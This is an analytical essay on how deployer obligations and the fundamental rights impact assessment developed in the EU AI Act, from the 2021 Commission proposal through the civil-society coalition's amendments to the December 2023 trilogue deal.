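# The Case for Deployer Obligations in the EU AI Act

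## The 2021 proposal and the few duties it gave to users of AI

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on AI. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it on 21 April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, adopted it in 2024 and amended it in 2026, postponing its strictest rules. The Act bans a few practices and regulates a larger group of "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications or helps decide who gets welfare. Most of the high-risk rules bind the organisations that develop these systems. Others, called deployer obligations, bind the employers, banks, police forces and public offices that use them. The Commission's draft contained few deployer obligations, and a coalition of civil-society groups argued for more throughout the negotiations.

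European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network based in Brussels, led that coalition. EDRi's *Our Network* counts more than 50 non-governmental organisations as members, including Access Now. Access Now helped draft the coalition's papers. It began in 2009 after Iran's turbulent presidential election, according to EDRi's *Member in the Spotlight*, and it combines policy work with a 24-hour security helpline for activists and journalists.

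The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) divided the duties mainly between two parties, the provider and the "user". The provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The user is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. The term can be confusing, because in everyday English a user could also be the clerk at the keyboard or the applicant filling in a form. The Commission had to specify in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that open an EU law, that workers managed by such systems should in principle not count as users. The lawmakers later replaced "user" with "deployer" and kept the definition almost unchanged. If a city uses a welfare tool, for example, the deployer is the city and not the caseworker who operates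 the tool.

### Why the provider came first

The Commission built the high-risk rules on EU product-safety law, which places hardly any duties on the buyer of a product. Before the first sale, a maker of toys or machinery has to show that the product meets the legal requirements. The maker signs a declaration that it does and attaches the CE marking, and the product may then be sold in every member state. National market surveillance authorities check goods already on sale and can order dangerous ones withdrawn.

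This model suited the Commission's legal basis for the proposal, which was chiefly Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. That article lets the EU harmonise national rules for the single market, and the Commission warned that some member states were already considering their own AI laws. A provider can check a system once, before sale, for the whole market, whereas every city hall and bank using it would have to repeat the check and might reach different answers about the same product. There is also a practical case for starting with the provider, because a city cannot repair a vendor's training data. The Commission also wanted one identifiable party to be responsible for each system, whether or not that party had designed it.

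Cost was also a factor. The European Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system priced at around €170,000, with perhaps another €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. It estimated that deployers would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on staff time for human oversight once the system was running.

The product model fitted some high-risk systems better than others. Where the AI is a safety component of a machine or a medical device, the existing procedures for that product could take in the new requirements. The other high-risk systems are stand-alone, and Annex III of the proposal lists their uses under eight headings: biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice. The Commission said that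 these systems mainly have implications for fundamental rights. Whether a system discriminates can depend a good deal on who uses it and on whom, but the provider finishes its check before the system is used.

The Commission dealt with this through "intended purpose". The provider had to state the use it had in mind, "including the specific context and conditions of use". That statement determined whether the system counted as high-risk, what data were suitable for training it, and which risks the provider had to examine. The provider also had to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse and how much knowledge and training it could expect of the deployer. The proposal therefore took context into account by relying on the provider to predict it. The coalition later objected that a provider cannot predict enough about the context in which a system will be used.

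### A city buys a welfare-scoring tool

Suppose a company sells a tool that scores benefit recipients by how likely their claims are to be fraudulent, and a city buys it to choose whose files its inspectors open first. The Commission official Kilian Gross presented the draft to national delegations in September 2021. His presentation, *Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act* (Gross, 2021), classed tools that detect benefit fraud as high-risk, along with tools that determine eligibility for housing and other social benefits. It did not class a tool that looks for irregularities in public money paid to companies as high-risk.

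Under the proposal, the tool would have travelled from the company to the city as follows.

1. The company builds the tool to meet Articles 8 to 15. It runs a risk-management process over the tool's whole life and trains it on data that are relevant, representative and "free of errors and complete". It writes technical documentation and instructions for use, builds in automatic logging, and designs the tool so that people can oversee it and overrule it. The tool has to reach a level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity appropriate to its purpose.
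2. The company carries out the conformity assessment, the check that the tool meets those requirements. It does this itself, by "internal control", and no outside body takes part.
3. It signs an EU declaration of conformity, which it keeps for ten years, and attaches the CE marking.
4. It registers the tool in an EU database that is open to the public.
5. It sells the tool to the city. From then on it collects information on how the tool performs, and it has 15 days at most to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority. If it substantially modifies the tool, it has to repeat the conformity assessment.

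In the second step, the Commission departed furthest from the strictest product rules, under which an independent "notified body" examines the product. It kept that examination only for systems under the biometric heading of Annex III, and even their providers could choose to assess themselves if they had fully applied the official technical standards. Its reasons were that the sector was very innovative and that expertise in auditing AI was still developing. More than half of those who gave a view on enforcement in the Commission's 2020 consultation, especially business associations, favoured combining self-assessment beforehand with enforcement afterwards.

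### What Article 29 required of the city

The city had no part in this until it bought the tool, when Article 29 began to apply. It then had to follow the company's instructions for use and monitor the tool on the basis of those instructions. Where it controlled the input data, as it would with its own benefit files, it had to make sure the data were relevant to the tool's intended purpose. It also had to keep any automatic logs it controlled. The company specified the human oversight measures, and the city decided how to organise its staff to carry them out.

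If the city had reason to think that the tool might endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff followed the instructions, it also had to suspend use and inform the company or the distributor. It had to do the same after a serious incident or a malfunction. The city would go to the authorities itself only if it could not reach the company.

This duty to stop is more demanding than the rest of the Article because it covers risks to rights that arise even when the tool works as designed. But the city had to act only once it had reasons for concern, and it had no duty to look for them beyond the monitoring set out in the vendor's instructions. If the instructions called for tracking the error rate, the city could do that for years without noticing that most inspections fell on single parents in two districts. The category of "serious incident" covered only death, serious damage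 to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure, so it would have included neither this pattern nor a family wrongly losing its rent allowance. The reporting rules also covered malfunctions that breach rights law, but a tool that ranks people as its designers intended has arguably not malfunctioned.

A few duties lay outside Article 29. Deployers of emotion-recognition or biometric-categorisation systems had to inform the people exposed to them, with an exception for some police uses, and anyone publishing a deepfake in a professional capacity generally had to label it. Article 28 also made the city a provider, with all of a provider's duties, if it used a tool meant for housing applications to look for benefit fraud, substantially modified the tool, or put it into service under its own name. A city that built a tool for its own use was a provider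 from the start.

EDRi's *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments* pointed out that in the ordinary case, where a city buys a tool and uses it as sold, the proposal did not require the deployer to analyse the effect on fundamental rights, equality, accessibility, the public interest or the environment. The deployer also did not have to consult the groups affected or take active steps to mitigate harm. The text of the proposal largely supports this, although it did require deployers to suspend a risky system, which is an active step, though a late one.

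The city did not have to publish anything either. A resident could learn from the EU database that the company's tool was on the market, but the proposal did not require the city to record there that it was using the tool, or to inform the people it scored. This would also have limited what supervisors could learn. The Commission gave equality bodies and other rights authorities the power to obtain any documentation that providers or deployers created or kept under the regulation. Such a body could get a long technical file from the company but only logs from the city.

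The draft did include other safeguards. A market surveillance authority could order corrective measures even against a system that met every requirement, if it put people's rights at risk. The general fine for breaking the rules was up to €20 million or, for companies, 4% of worldwide turnover if that was higher, though each member state could decide whether to fine its public bodies. The Commission also stated in a recital that a system's high-risk status does not make its use lawful. It left the deployer's duties under other laws unchanged, so the city remained bound by equality law, welfare law and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. Most of these laws are enforced after someone has suffered harm and complained, though a defender of the draft could fairly say that the Act was never meant to provide the same protection.

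### The assessment that data protection law already required

Data protection law was the main exception. Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation that decides why and how to process personal data to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before any processing that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. In the assessment, the organisation describes the processing, examines whether it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks and the measures it will take against them. Police forces have a similar duty under a separate directive. The city in the example would almost certainly have to carry out a DPIA, since it would be scoring people systematically to decide whom to investigate.

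The last paragraph of Article 29 in the European Commission's proposal required deployers to use the information in the provider's instructions when they carried out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which was an existing duty under data protection law. This was useful, because a city can hardly assess a tool without knowing its accuracy and limits. But the provision required no new assessment, not even a DPIA where data protection law did not already require one.

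What a DPIA covers depends partly on who writes it. The phrase "rights and freedoms" is broad enough to include discrimination, and a conscientious official could examine it thoroughly. But the assessment starts from the processing of personal data, such as which files the city may combine, how long it keeps them and who can see them. Some of the effects that matter most to benefit recipients are less directly about data. Inspections may frighten eligible people out of claiming, a household may have to live without its payment during the investigation, and a resident with a disability may find no usable way to contest the score. A city could complete a DPIA and give these effects only a line or two.

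The procedure also has gaps. The GDPR requires the organisation to seek the views of the people concerned only "where appropriate", and does not require it to publish the result. The organisation has to tell the data protection authority about the plan in advance only if the risk would remain high despite the safeguards.

EDRi quotes a speech that Alexandra van Huffelen, then the Dutch minister for digitalisation, gave in Brussels in March 2022. She said the draft Act had developers assess certain risks, while "privacy legislation asks deployers to assess privacy risks in particular". She questioned whether that was enough, and pointed to a broader human-rights assessment for algorithms that the Netherlands had already developed.

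## The argument that harm depends on how AI is used, 2021 to 2022

The coalition publicly called for explicit obligations on deployers on 30 November 2021, seven months after the Commission's proposal, in a joint statement called *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights*. This was the third of its nine goals for Parliament and the Council, which ranged from wider bans to environmental reporting. Ten groups drafted the statement, including EDRi, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and the European Disability Forum.

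The number of signatories varies by source and date. The statement itself lists 114, and Statewatch's *EU*, a news item from the same day, gives 115. EDRi's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* (2021) gives 119 organisations besides EDRi, and *Calling for an EU AI Act that puts fundamental rights first* (2021), from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), gives 120 besides ECNL. More groups signed later, and the total had reached 123 by 4 May 2022, according to EDRi's *Civil society reacts to European Parliament AI Act draft Report* (2022). Most signatories campaign for various rights, but the list on EDRi's launch page also includes the Cities Coalition for Digital Rights, a network of city governments, which would have had to carry out the new duties themselves.

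The signatories wanted deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before using a high-risk system. A FRIA is a written assessment of how the system's use may affect people's rights. They also wanted deployers to verify that the system complies with the Act and to upload the results of the assessment to the EU database. For systems outside the high-risk list, they asked only that the law encourage a preliminary assessment.

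In May 2022 EDRi published papers that turned the goals into amendments. *The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* lists fifteen of them, and different groups led the drafting on different subjects. *Introduce obligations on users of high-risk AI systems* gives the reasoning on deployers.

### The reasoning

The argument in that paper has four steps:

1. Part of the risk of a high-risk system comes from the purpose for which an organisation uses it and the setting in which it does so.
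2. The provider makes its check before the system is in use, and it cannot foresee every setting.
3. The provider's check therefore cannot find all of the risk.
4. The deployer knows the setting, so the law should make the deployer assess the rest.

EDRi accepted that the provider's check may find a system's main technical faults, but said it would miss other problems. In its example, a facial authentication system might meet every technical requirement in the Act and still, when used in a particular shopping centre, break data protection and equality law, put shoppers under disproportionate surveillance and discourage them from exercising their rights.

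The example is awkward because facial authentication normally means checking that a person is who they claim to be, whereas Annex III of the proposal listed remote identification, which compares faces at a distance with a database. The coalition's own joint statement asked lawmakers to add "verification" to that heading. A system that only verified identities might therefore not have been high-risk under the proposal as it stood. A provider could also foresee that a camera system for shopping centres would watch shoppers. The example would be stronger if the harm depended on the particular centre, for instance if it also housed the local benefits office, so that people could not avoid the cameras.

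Few people disputed that a provider's foresight is limited. In October 2021 the *Joint Letter on AI Proposal* (2021), which a Polish employers' association posted, also argued this on behalf of providers. It said that companies offering general-purpose software interfaces or open-source models often lack both the knowledge and the means to meet the Act's requirements when someone else puts the product to a high-risk use, such as when police decide to use a deepfake detector.

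The Commission answered this argument by relying on a system's stated intended purpose, since a deployer that departed from that purpose became a provider itself. This weakens some examples used by supporters of deployer duties. The legal opinion *Ensuring consideration of fundamental rights in the EU AI Act* (Lawrence-Archer, 2023) compared a tool that predicts problem-solving skill in an online game with the same tool sorting applicants for public jobs. The two uses have very different effects on rights, but they also have different purposes, so the Act would treat them differently without any help from the deployer.

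The argument is more persuasive where the purpose stays the same. Suppose two cities buy the welfare-scoring tool from the previous section and use it as the vendor intends. One telephones the people with high scores and keeps paying them. The other stops their payments until an inspector has visited, which takes two months. The vendor can warn about this in its instructions, but it does not run either benefits office and cannot know how long people wait for an inspection.

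It is less obvious that the deployer should assess the remaining risk, since a supervisor or an outside auditor could do it instead. EDRi's reason was that the deployer is closest to the facts, but a city that has already paid for a tool also has an interest in finding it acceptable. EDRi raised the same doubt about providers, complaining that the proposal left private companies to detect harm whether or not they had the "relevant expertise, resources, and vested interest" to do it. The coalition relied mainly on publicity and did not propose that a public authority approve each assessment.

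People cannot challenge a system if they do not know that a public office or company is using it on them, and the proposed EU database would not have named deployers. A published assessment and a register of uses would give them, and the organisations acting for them, information they could use to bring a challenge.

The other reason concerned power. EDRi argued that a law based on the assumption that providers can fix every problem strengthens large technology firms and lets them set the terms of public services. The argument has some merit, because whoever decides what error rate is acceptable in a welfare tool is making a welfare policy decision. But requiring a small city to write an assessment gives it little bargaining power over a large vendor, and the city would depend on that vendor for much of the information in the assessment.

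### The Dutch precedent

EDRi pointed to the Netherlands to show that governments would accept such duties. The assessment that van Huffelen mentioned in her speech was the Dutch interior ministry's Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes (IAMA). Teams use it to examine their reasons for using an algorithm, the data and the algorithm itself, how staff will act on the output, and the fundamental rights at stake.

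EDRi wrote that IAMA "requires public authorities to conduct impact assessments", which seems to overstate its status. A footnote in AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society reacts to EP AI Act draft Report* cites a motion in which Dutch members of parliament called for mandatory assessments before algorithms are used to evaluate people or make decisions about them. The motion would have had little purpose if IAMA had been compulsory. Van Huffelen also said that IAMA calls for everyone involved throughout a system's product cycle to consider the risks to rights. IAMA was therefore a precedent for developers and deployers sharing the work, and better evidence that such an assessment was practicable than that a legal duty would work.

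### Draft Articles 29a and 29b

The coalition wrote its demand as two new articles, which EDRi published with the rest of its amendments. The articles would have covered the stand-alone high-risk systems listed in Annex III, with no exemption for small firms, police forces or private companies.

Article 29a requires the deployer to define, before using a system, the categories of people and groups that the use is likely to affect. The city with the welfare tool would have to name benefit claimants, and presumably their children and anyone else who lives on the payment.

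Article 29b then requires an assessment in the context of use. It has to cover at least eight points:

- the purpose for which the deployer will use the system;
- where it will use the system, and for how long;
- whether the system is lawful under EU and national law, including fundamental rights and accessibility law, and how far it complies with the Act;
- the likely effect on fundamental rights, including indirect effects;
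- any specific risk of harm to marginalised people or groups at risk of discrimination, or of greater inequality;
- the foreseeable effect on the environment, including energy use;
- any other harm to the public interest;
- the steps the deployer will take against these harms, and how effective they are likely to be.

Most of these are questions about the city's own plans. To check compliance with the Act, however, the city would have to verify the vendor's work. It could read the vendor's documents and confirm that the CE marking was there, but it could not easily retest the training data.

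Under the remaining paragraphs, a deployer that cannot identify adequate steps to mitigate the risks may not use the system. This goes well beyond the duty in Article 29 of the proposal to suspend use, though the deployer itself would judge whether its steps were adequate. Market surveillance authorities could take the assessment into account when investigating a risky system.

The draft required the deployer to notify the relevant national authorities and interested organisations during the assessment, including equality bodies, consumer agencies, data protection authorities and the "social partners" (unions and employers), and to give them six weeks to respond. If the deployer found a particular risk to a specific group, it also had to notify organisations that represent that group. The deployer did not have to follow their advice or publish their replies.

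A deployer that goes ahead must publish the results in the EU database when it registers its use. It must repeat the assessment for each new deployment, a term the draft left undefined. A city that extended its tool from housing benefit to disability benefit would surely need a new assessment, but it is less clear whether a second office or a major software update would count. If the deployer must already do a DPIA, it does the two assessments together. It must use the information the provider supplies, and all its duties under Article 29 still apply.

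ECNL's *Risk designation and impact assessments* (2022) contains almost the same clauses but goes further. It would have required deployers of all AI systems to carry out an assessment, with a basic checklist for systems outside the high-risk list. Providers of high-risk systems would also have had to assess the effect on rights as part of the conformity assessment.

The coalition meant the assessment to work together with new rights for the people affected. EDRi's *Ensure rights and redress for people impacted by AI systems* (2022) objected that existing law leaves people to prove their case without knowing how the system works, or even that anyone used one. It proposed a right to complain to a national authority, which would have three months to investigate and reply, and a right to go to court if the authority did nothing. Under the proposal, public-interest organisations could complain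 without waiting for a victim to come forward. People could also ask the deployer to explain a significant decision, including which of their data had mattered most and what part a human had played, and could sue the deployer and claim compensation.

### The childcare benefits scandal

The best-known European case of harm from fraud scoring is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. EDRi's launch page mentioned fraud detection that wrongly targeted poor, working-class and migrant areas, but did not name the Dutch case. That case is an imperfect example of the argument that harm depends on how AI is used.

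From 2013 the Dutch tax administration, which also pays benefits, used a risk-scoring model to select applications for childcare benefit for closer checks. One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials stopped payments to thousands of families and made them repay earlier ones, often tens of thousands of euros, sometimes because of small paperwork mistakes. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. That December the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory processing of data on nationality.

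As far as the public record shows, the tax administration built the model itself. Under the Commission's proposal it would therefore have been both provider and deployer, with all the duties of a provider, including the duty to examine its data for bias. Because the provider also ran the benefits office, the case does not show that providers are too far from where a system is used to see the harm, and rules for providers alone would have applied to the tax administration.

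The case does support the complaint that a technical check is too narrow, because much of the damage came from outside the model. A fraud team stopped payments to all the clients of certain childcare agencies, and for years the tax administration and the highest administrative court read the law as requiring full repayment after minor errors. A file on accuracy and training data would have covered little of this. Article 29b would have required the tax administration to consider at least the consequences for families the model selected, and to publish its conclusions. The duty to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) came into force only in 2018, five years after the tax administration began using the model.

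It is unclear whether a FRIA would have prevented the harm. Officials who saw nothing wrong with using nationality as an indicator might well have written that the risk was small. Giving outside bodies six weeks to respond and publishing the results would probably have mattered more than the form, because parents spent years trying to learn why officials had singled them out.

### Objections and replies

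Business groups opposed the FRIA most fully in 2023, after Parliament had taken up much of the coalition's draft. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Act trilogues* (2023) called the FRIA "merely duplicative". DIGITALEUROPE is a trade association whose members include Google and Microsoft, but also banks such as ING and Santander, which would be deployers. It argued that the provider's risk assessment already protects fundamental rights, that the FRIA overlaps with the DPIA, and that the FRIA makes little sense for many industrial systems. If lawmakers insisted on several assessments, DIGITALEUROPE wanted companies to be allowed to combine them.

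The coalition's draft already provided for doing the FRIA and the DPIA together, which partly answers the complaint that they overlap. Lawrence-Archer, who was instructed to write an opinion on the charge of duplication, found two main gaps in the DPIA that a FRIA could fill. First, a DPIA is required only for personal data, so police could use anonymous crime statistics to decide which districts to patrol without having to do one. Second, he found that guidance from the French, Dutch and Irish authorities emphasised leaks and privacy and contained little about discrimination. He admitted that he could not prove that DPIAs neglect other rights, because organisations rarely publish their assessments.

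Some of his examples prove less than he wanted. One is a railway that uses anonymous data to raise fares at busy times, but Annex III did not list rail fares, so the railway would not have owed a FRIA either. He also noted that a tool for scheduling job interviews could be high-risk under the Act without triggering a DPIA. The two laws do differ there, though a business might reply that scheduling interviews is harmless and needs no assessment. For a system like the welfare tool, where the city owes a DPIA anyway, the FRIA would mainly add publication, outside comment and a clear duty not to proceed. These additions are substantial, but a stronger DPIA could also have included them.

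The burden would fall hardest on small firms. BusinessEurope's *The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act)* (2021) warned that administrative burden from the Act could discourage investment. Under the coalition's draft, a ten-person company that wanted software to sort job applications would have had to write to several public bodies and wait six weeks. ECNL replied that a basic assessment should not be expensive, that many deployers could build on the DPIAs they already carry out, and that Facebook and Open Loop had tested an assessment framework with ten European start-ups. But a test with ten AI start-ups is weak evidence of what the work would cost a small employer that only buys a tool. Parliament later excused smaller firms from the consultation, which suggests that the objection had some merit.

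Deployers may also lack the technical knowledge to meet their obligations. Members of the coalition acknowledged this in October 2022 in an open letter about general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can be adapted to many tasks. In *Call for better protections of people affected at the source*, Access Now, EDRi and eight other organisations wrote that deployers generally do not control the model, do not know the thinking behind its design and could not understand its data. They added that this did not let deployers "off the hook", since deployers are best placed to handle human oversight and testing for their own high-risk use.

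That division of labour is sensible for some harms. A benefits office can work out what happens to a family whose payment stops without an engineer's help. Discrimination is harder to assess, because finding it requires both the provider's knowledge of the model and the deployer's knowledge of the local population. The deployer would depend on the quality of the provider's information, and might not know what to ask for.

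DIGITALEUROPE called a further assessment by deployers "unnecessary at best", yet in the same paper it said that deployers of general-purpose AI are "best positioned" to comply with the Act's full requirements, because risks often depend on the context. These claims are difficult to reconcile unless providers can assess the risk only when they have stated an intended purpose. But that explanation relies heavily on the statement of purpose, which would not have distinguished between the two cities with the same welfare tool.

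Another worry is that deployers would treat the assessment as paperwork. The coalition had complained that most providers assess themselves, yet it proposed another self-assessment. Its safeguards were publication, outside comment, a ban on use without adequate mitigation and a right to complain. Without them the objection would be hard to answer, and rights groups later raised it themselves. Amnesty International complained in *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024) that the final law requires deployers to list risks but does not explicitly require them to decide whether those risks are acceptable.

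The last objection is that providers could use deployer duties to pass responsibility down to their customers. Belgium raised a version of this in comments to the Council of the EU (2021), asking whether the parties could settle liability by contract, with the risk that all of it would fall on the deployer. The *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act* called for "contractual freedom" to allocate responsibilities, and DIGITALEUROPE wanted companies to be able to assign compliance duties by contract. A city negotiating with one of the world's largest software companies would probably have to accept the company's terms.

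The coalition replied that deployer duties should add to the provider's duties, not replace them. In the October 2022 letter, the organisations asked that providers of general-purpose AI be required to meet all the requirements for high-risk systems, however they made their products available. They argued that there were only a handful of such providers, all well resourced, and that one fault in a model would carry over into hundreds of products built on it.

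The coalition's clause on compensation fits badly with this. It gave anyone harmed by a breach of the Act a claim against the deployer and did not mention the provider. Read literally, the clause would have made a city compensate residents for harm caused by a vendor's faulty training data. The city would then have had to try to recover the money from the vendor, under a contract that the vendor had probably drafted.

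## How the demand fared in Parliament, Council and the final negotiations, 2022 to 2023

Parliament and the Council each had to adopt a position on the Commission's proposal before negotiating the final law. The Council adopted its position first, in December 2022, and left the FRIA out. Parliament voted to require one in June 2023, in an article that took much of its wording from the coalition's draft. The deal they reached that December requires far fewer deployers to carry out a FRIA than Parliament wanted.

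### The Council's position, December 2022

In late 2022 Czechia held the Council presidency, which rotates among member states every six months. On 17 October twelve organisations sent an open letter to the Czech Presidency and EU ministers, according to the European Disability Forum's *Artificial Intelligence Act needs to protect human rights*. They asked that deployers publish a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) in the EU database before using any high-risk system, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society open letter demands to ensure fundamental rights protections*. Seven weeks later the ministers unanimously adopted a position that did not include a FRIA requirement.

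The Council's general approach added several smaller duties for deployers. They would have to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, keep logs for at least six months, and cooperate with national authorities. Public authorities would also have to register their use of a high-risk system in the EU database, and could not use a system that was missing from it. The Council exempted police, border, immigration and asylum authorities from registration.

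Under this text, residents could have learned from the database that their city was using the welfare-scoring tool, but the city would still not have had to assess how the tool might affect them. Residents could have complained to the market surveillance authority, which would have handled their complaints under its own procedures, without the three-month limit the coalition wanted.

The Council also reduced the number of systems covered. It removed crime analytics from Annex III and exempted systems from high-risk status if their output was "purely accessory" to a decision. A city might have argued that this exemption applied to its welfare scores because they only helped inspectors choose which file to open first.

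### Parliament's Article 29a

Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, led the work in Parliament as rapporteurs. Their draft report of April 2022 seems to have contained no requirement for a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). By January 2023, according to the news site Euractiv, they had added one to the compromise text they were negotiating with other political groups. Parliament adopted it as Article 29a on 14 June 2023. The vote on the whole package was 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

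Article 29a covered public and private deployers of all Annex III systems except those used in critical infrastructure. It would have applied to the city with the welfare tool and to a private employer using software to sort job applications. Before using a system, the deployer would have had to assess the system's impact "in the specific context of use".

Parliament's text required the assessment to cover nearly everything in the coalition's draft, from the purpose of the use to a plan for mitigating the harms. Parliament added one point, on how the deployer would govern the system, including human oversight, complaints and redress. It left out the coalition's references to indirect effects, other harm to the public interest and how well the mitigation was likely to work. It also dropped the check on whether the system complied with the Act, which deployers would have struggled to carry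 out.

The procedure changed more than the contents did:

| | Coalition's draft, 2022 | Parliament's Article 29a, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| When to assess | Before each new deployment | Before the first use, and again if the assessment no longer holds; deployers may reuse earlier assessments in similar cases |
| If the deployer cannot mitigate the harm | It may not use the system | It may not use the system, and must inform the provider and the national supervisory authority |
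| Consultation | Six weeks, for all deployers | Six weeks, but voluntary for small and medium-sized firms; public authorities may be exempt in emergencies |
| Publication | All deployers publish the results | Public authorities and "gatekeepers" publish a summary |

Gatekeepers are the very large online platforms designated under the EU's Digital Markets Act, so most private deployers would not have had to publish anything about their fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA).

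The consultation clause is the clearest case of copying. EDRi's working draft and Parliament's text both list "equality bodies, consumer protection agencies, social partners and data protection agencies" and then give "a period of six weeks for bodies to respond". The clauses on the purpose of the use and on its place and duration also match word for word.

Parliament may have introduced a mistake while reworking another clause. The coalition wanted deployers who already owed a DPIA to do both assessments together and publish the FRIA as an addendum. Parliament's version required them to publish the DPIA as the addendum, although Article 29 required them to publish only a summary. Under a literal reading, an ordinary company could have kept its FRIA private but would have had to publish its whole DPIA. *A Deeper Look into the EU AI Act Trilogues*, by the lawyers Waem and Demircan (2023),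 described the links between the two assessments as "not so clear".

Parliament also strengthened Article 29 itself. Its version required deployers to tell people when an Annex III system made or helped make decisions about them, and to mention their right to an explanation. The coalition had campaigned for both. Employers had to consult workers' representatives, with the aim of reaching an agreement, before introducing a high-risk system at work. After a serious incident, deployers had to inform the national authority as well as the provider.

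### Pressure on the negotiators

The trilogues began on the day of Parliament's vote, and the Council soon showed signs of moving. On 29 June the incoming Spanish Presidency asked governments for their positions on disputed issues, which included the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), according to CDT, a digital-rights organisation. In early July, Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, Presidency of EU Council sounds out Member States* reported that the Council's position relied on the GDPR instead of a FRIA. Agence Europe expected the Presidency to suggest moving closer to Parliament but dropping the six-week consultation. On 10 July the Presidency asked governments whether they could be flexible, according to Agence Europe's *Under ‘AI Act’, Council of the EU could accept European Parliament's request*.

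That month the coalition published a new joint statement, which appears in Access Now's *A civil society statement on fundamental rights*. Amnesty International's *EU Trilogues* lists 150 supporters, counting two organisations twice. The coalition asked that every public and private deployer carry out and publish a FRIA before each deployment, and involve civil society and the people affected in it. This was more than Parliament had asked for, since its text excused most private deployers from publication and did not require a new assessment for each deployment. Trilogues usually end between the two institutions' positions, so the coalition had little chance of winning these points back.

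The campaign group Avaaz was more willing to compromise. In a brief from September 2023, it suggested that lawmakers could limit the FRIA to the highest-risk uses, such as medicine, policing and border control. But its own examples of harm included a German credit-scoring agency and a Croatian tool that rated people's employability, and such a narrow duty would probably have excluded both. Avaaz also argued that a FRIA would make healthcare providers consider whether skin-cancer software works less well on darker skin. But Article 29a covered only the uses in Annex III, whereas such software is normally high-risk because it is a medical device.

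Avaaz answered the objection about cost with a poll of 800 people working in small and medium-sized Spanish firms, 85.2% of whom thought the law should require all companies to assess the effect on human rights before using high-risk AI. The poll is weak evidence of what small firms wanted, because employees would not have to pay for the assessments and only one in three respondents used or developed AI at work. On overlap with data protection law, Avaaz relied on Lawrence-Archer's opinion, which it had commissioned from the agency AWO (2023).

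The same month, more than a hundred academics signed an open letter organised by the Brussels Privacy Hub, a university research centre. They asked for clear criteria, a published summary and participation by the people affected. They also wanted independent public authorities to take part in the assessments or audit them, which would have partly addressed the complaint that deployers were judging themselves.

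### The Council narrows the duty

By November the negotiators had accepted that the Act would require some kind of FRIA and were arguing mainly about who would have to do one. Waem and Demircan reported that the Council and many critics feared the extra burden could deter companies from using AI in Europe. The Council had offered three options: limiting the assessment to matters the rest of the Act did not cover, having deployers submit information through a standard form, or merging the FRIA into the other requirements for high-risk systems. Under all three, only public authorities would have had to carry out a FRIA.

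The Council's stated reason for the exemption was that private companies would have similar duties under a planned EU directive on corporate due diligence. That was a poor reason for exempting most employers, because the Commission had designed the directive for large companies, generally those with more than 500 employees. Neither law would have required a firm with a hundred employees to assess the effect on human rights of using software to sort job applicants.

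Several organisations objected to this narrowing. Eurocadres, a trade union body for professionals and managers, warned in *AI Act being blunted?* that the Spanish Presidency's compromise would shift the FRIA away from workplaces. Equinet and ENNHRI (2023), the European networks of equality bodies and national human rights institutions, asked negotiators to keep the private sector in scope. The coalition made the same request in a status report, Amnesty International's *EU AI Act Trilogues*, arguing that the risks are no less severe when a private company uses the system, for example on its own staff.

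On 24 November the Spanish Presidency of the Council told the other governments that some form of FRIA was "absolutely necessary" for a deal with Parliament. It proposed a version that would be "relatively light and easy to comply with":

- Only public bodies and private providers of services of general interest would have to do it.
- They would assess only what other legal duties, such as the DPIA, did not cover.
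- They would check that the provider had met certain duties of its own, and then concentrate on the risks that remained.
- Public-sector deployers could send the results to the market surveillance authority on a standard form instead of consulting for six weeks.

The Presidency added that the FRIA was closely linked to the disputes over banned practices and exceptions for the police. Governments had very little room to compromise on the bans, and the Presidency wanted to keep almost all the police exceptions. Governments may therefore have accepted a light FRIA partly to get their way on policing, though the Presidency did not say so.

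The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December, after more than 36 hours of talks, according to EDRi's *EU AI Act* (2023). The resulting text, released by the Council in January 2024, is close to the Spanish proposal. According to Technology's Legal Edge, a blog by the law firm DLA Piper, the FRIA would apply to public bodies, private operators providing public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The Presidency's November note had not singled out credit scoring or insurance, so Parliament presumably won that addition. But an ordinary private employer using hiring software no longer had to do a FRIA.

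The six-week consultation and the explicit ban on use without a mitigation plan also disappeared. Deployers would instead notify the market surveillance authority of the results. Public authorities would enter a summary in the EU database, but private deployers would not, as Amnesty International pointed out.

Accounts of the talks attribute the narrower duty to the Council as a whole, so it is hard to say which governments pressed for it. France is a plausible candidate. After the deal, Access Now's *What's not in the EU AI Act deal* cited a Politico report that the French government wanted further discussions to preserve "the capacity for innovation", though this concerned the Act in general rather than the FRIA.

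### How much the campaign caused

Members of the coalition took some of the credit for the FRIA. ECNL's *EU reaches agreement on the Artificial Intelligence Act* linked it to two years of advocacy with EDRi's coalition, and AlgorithmWatch attributed it to lobbying by civil society. Both organisations followed the negotiations closely, but they had an interest in claiming success.

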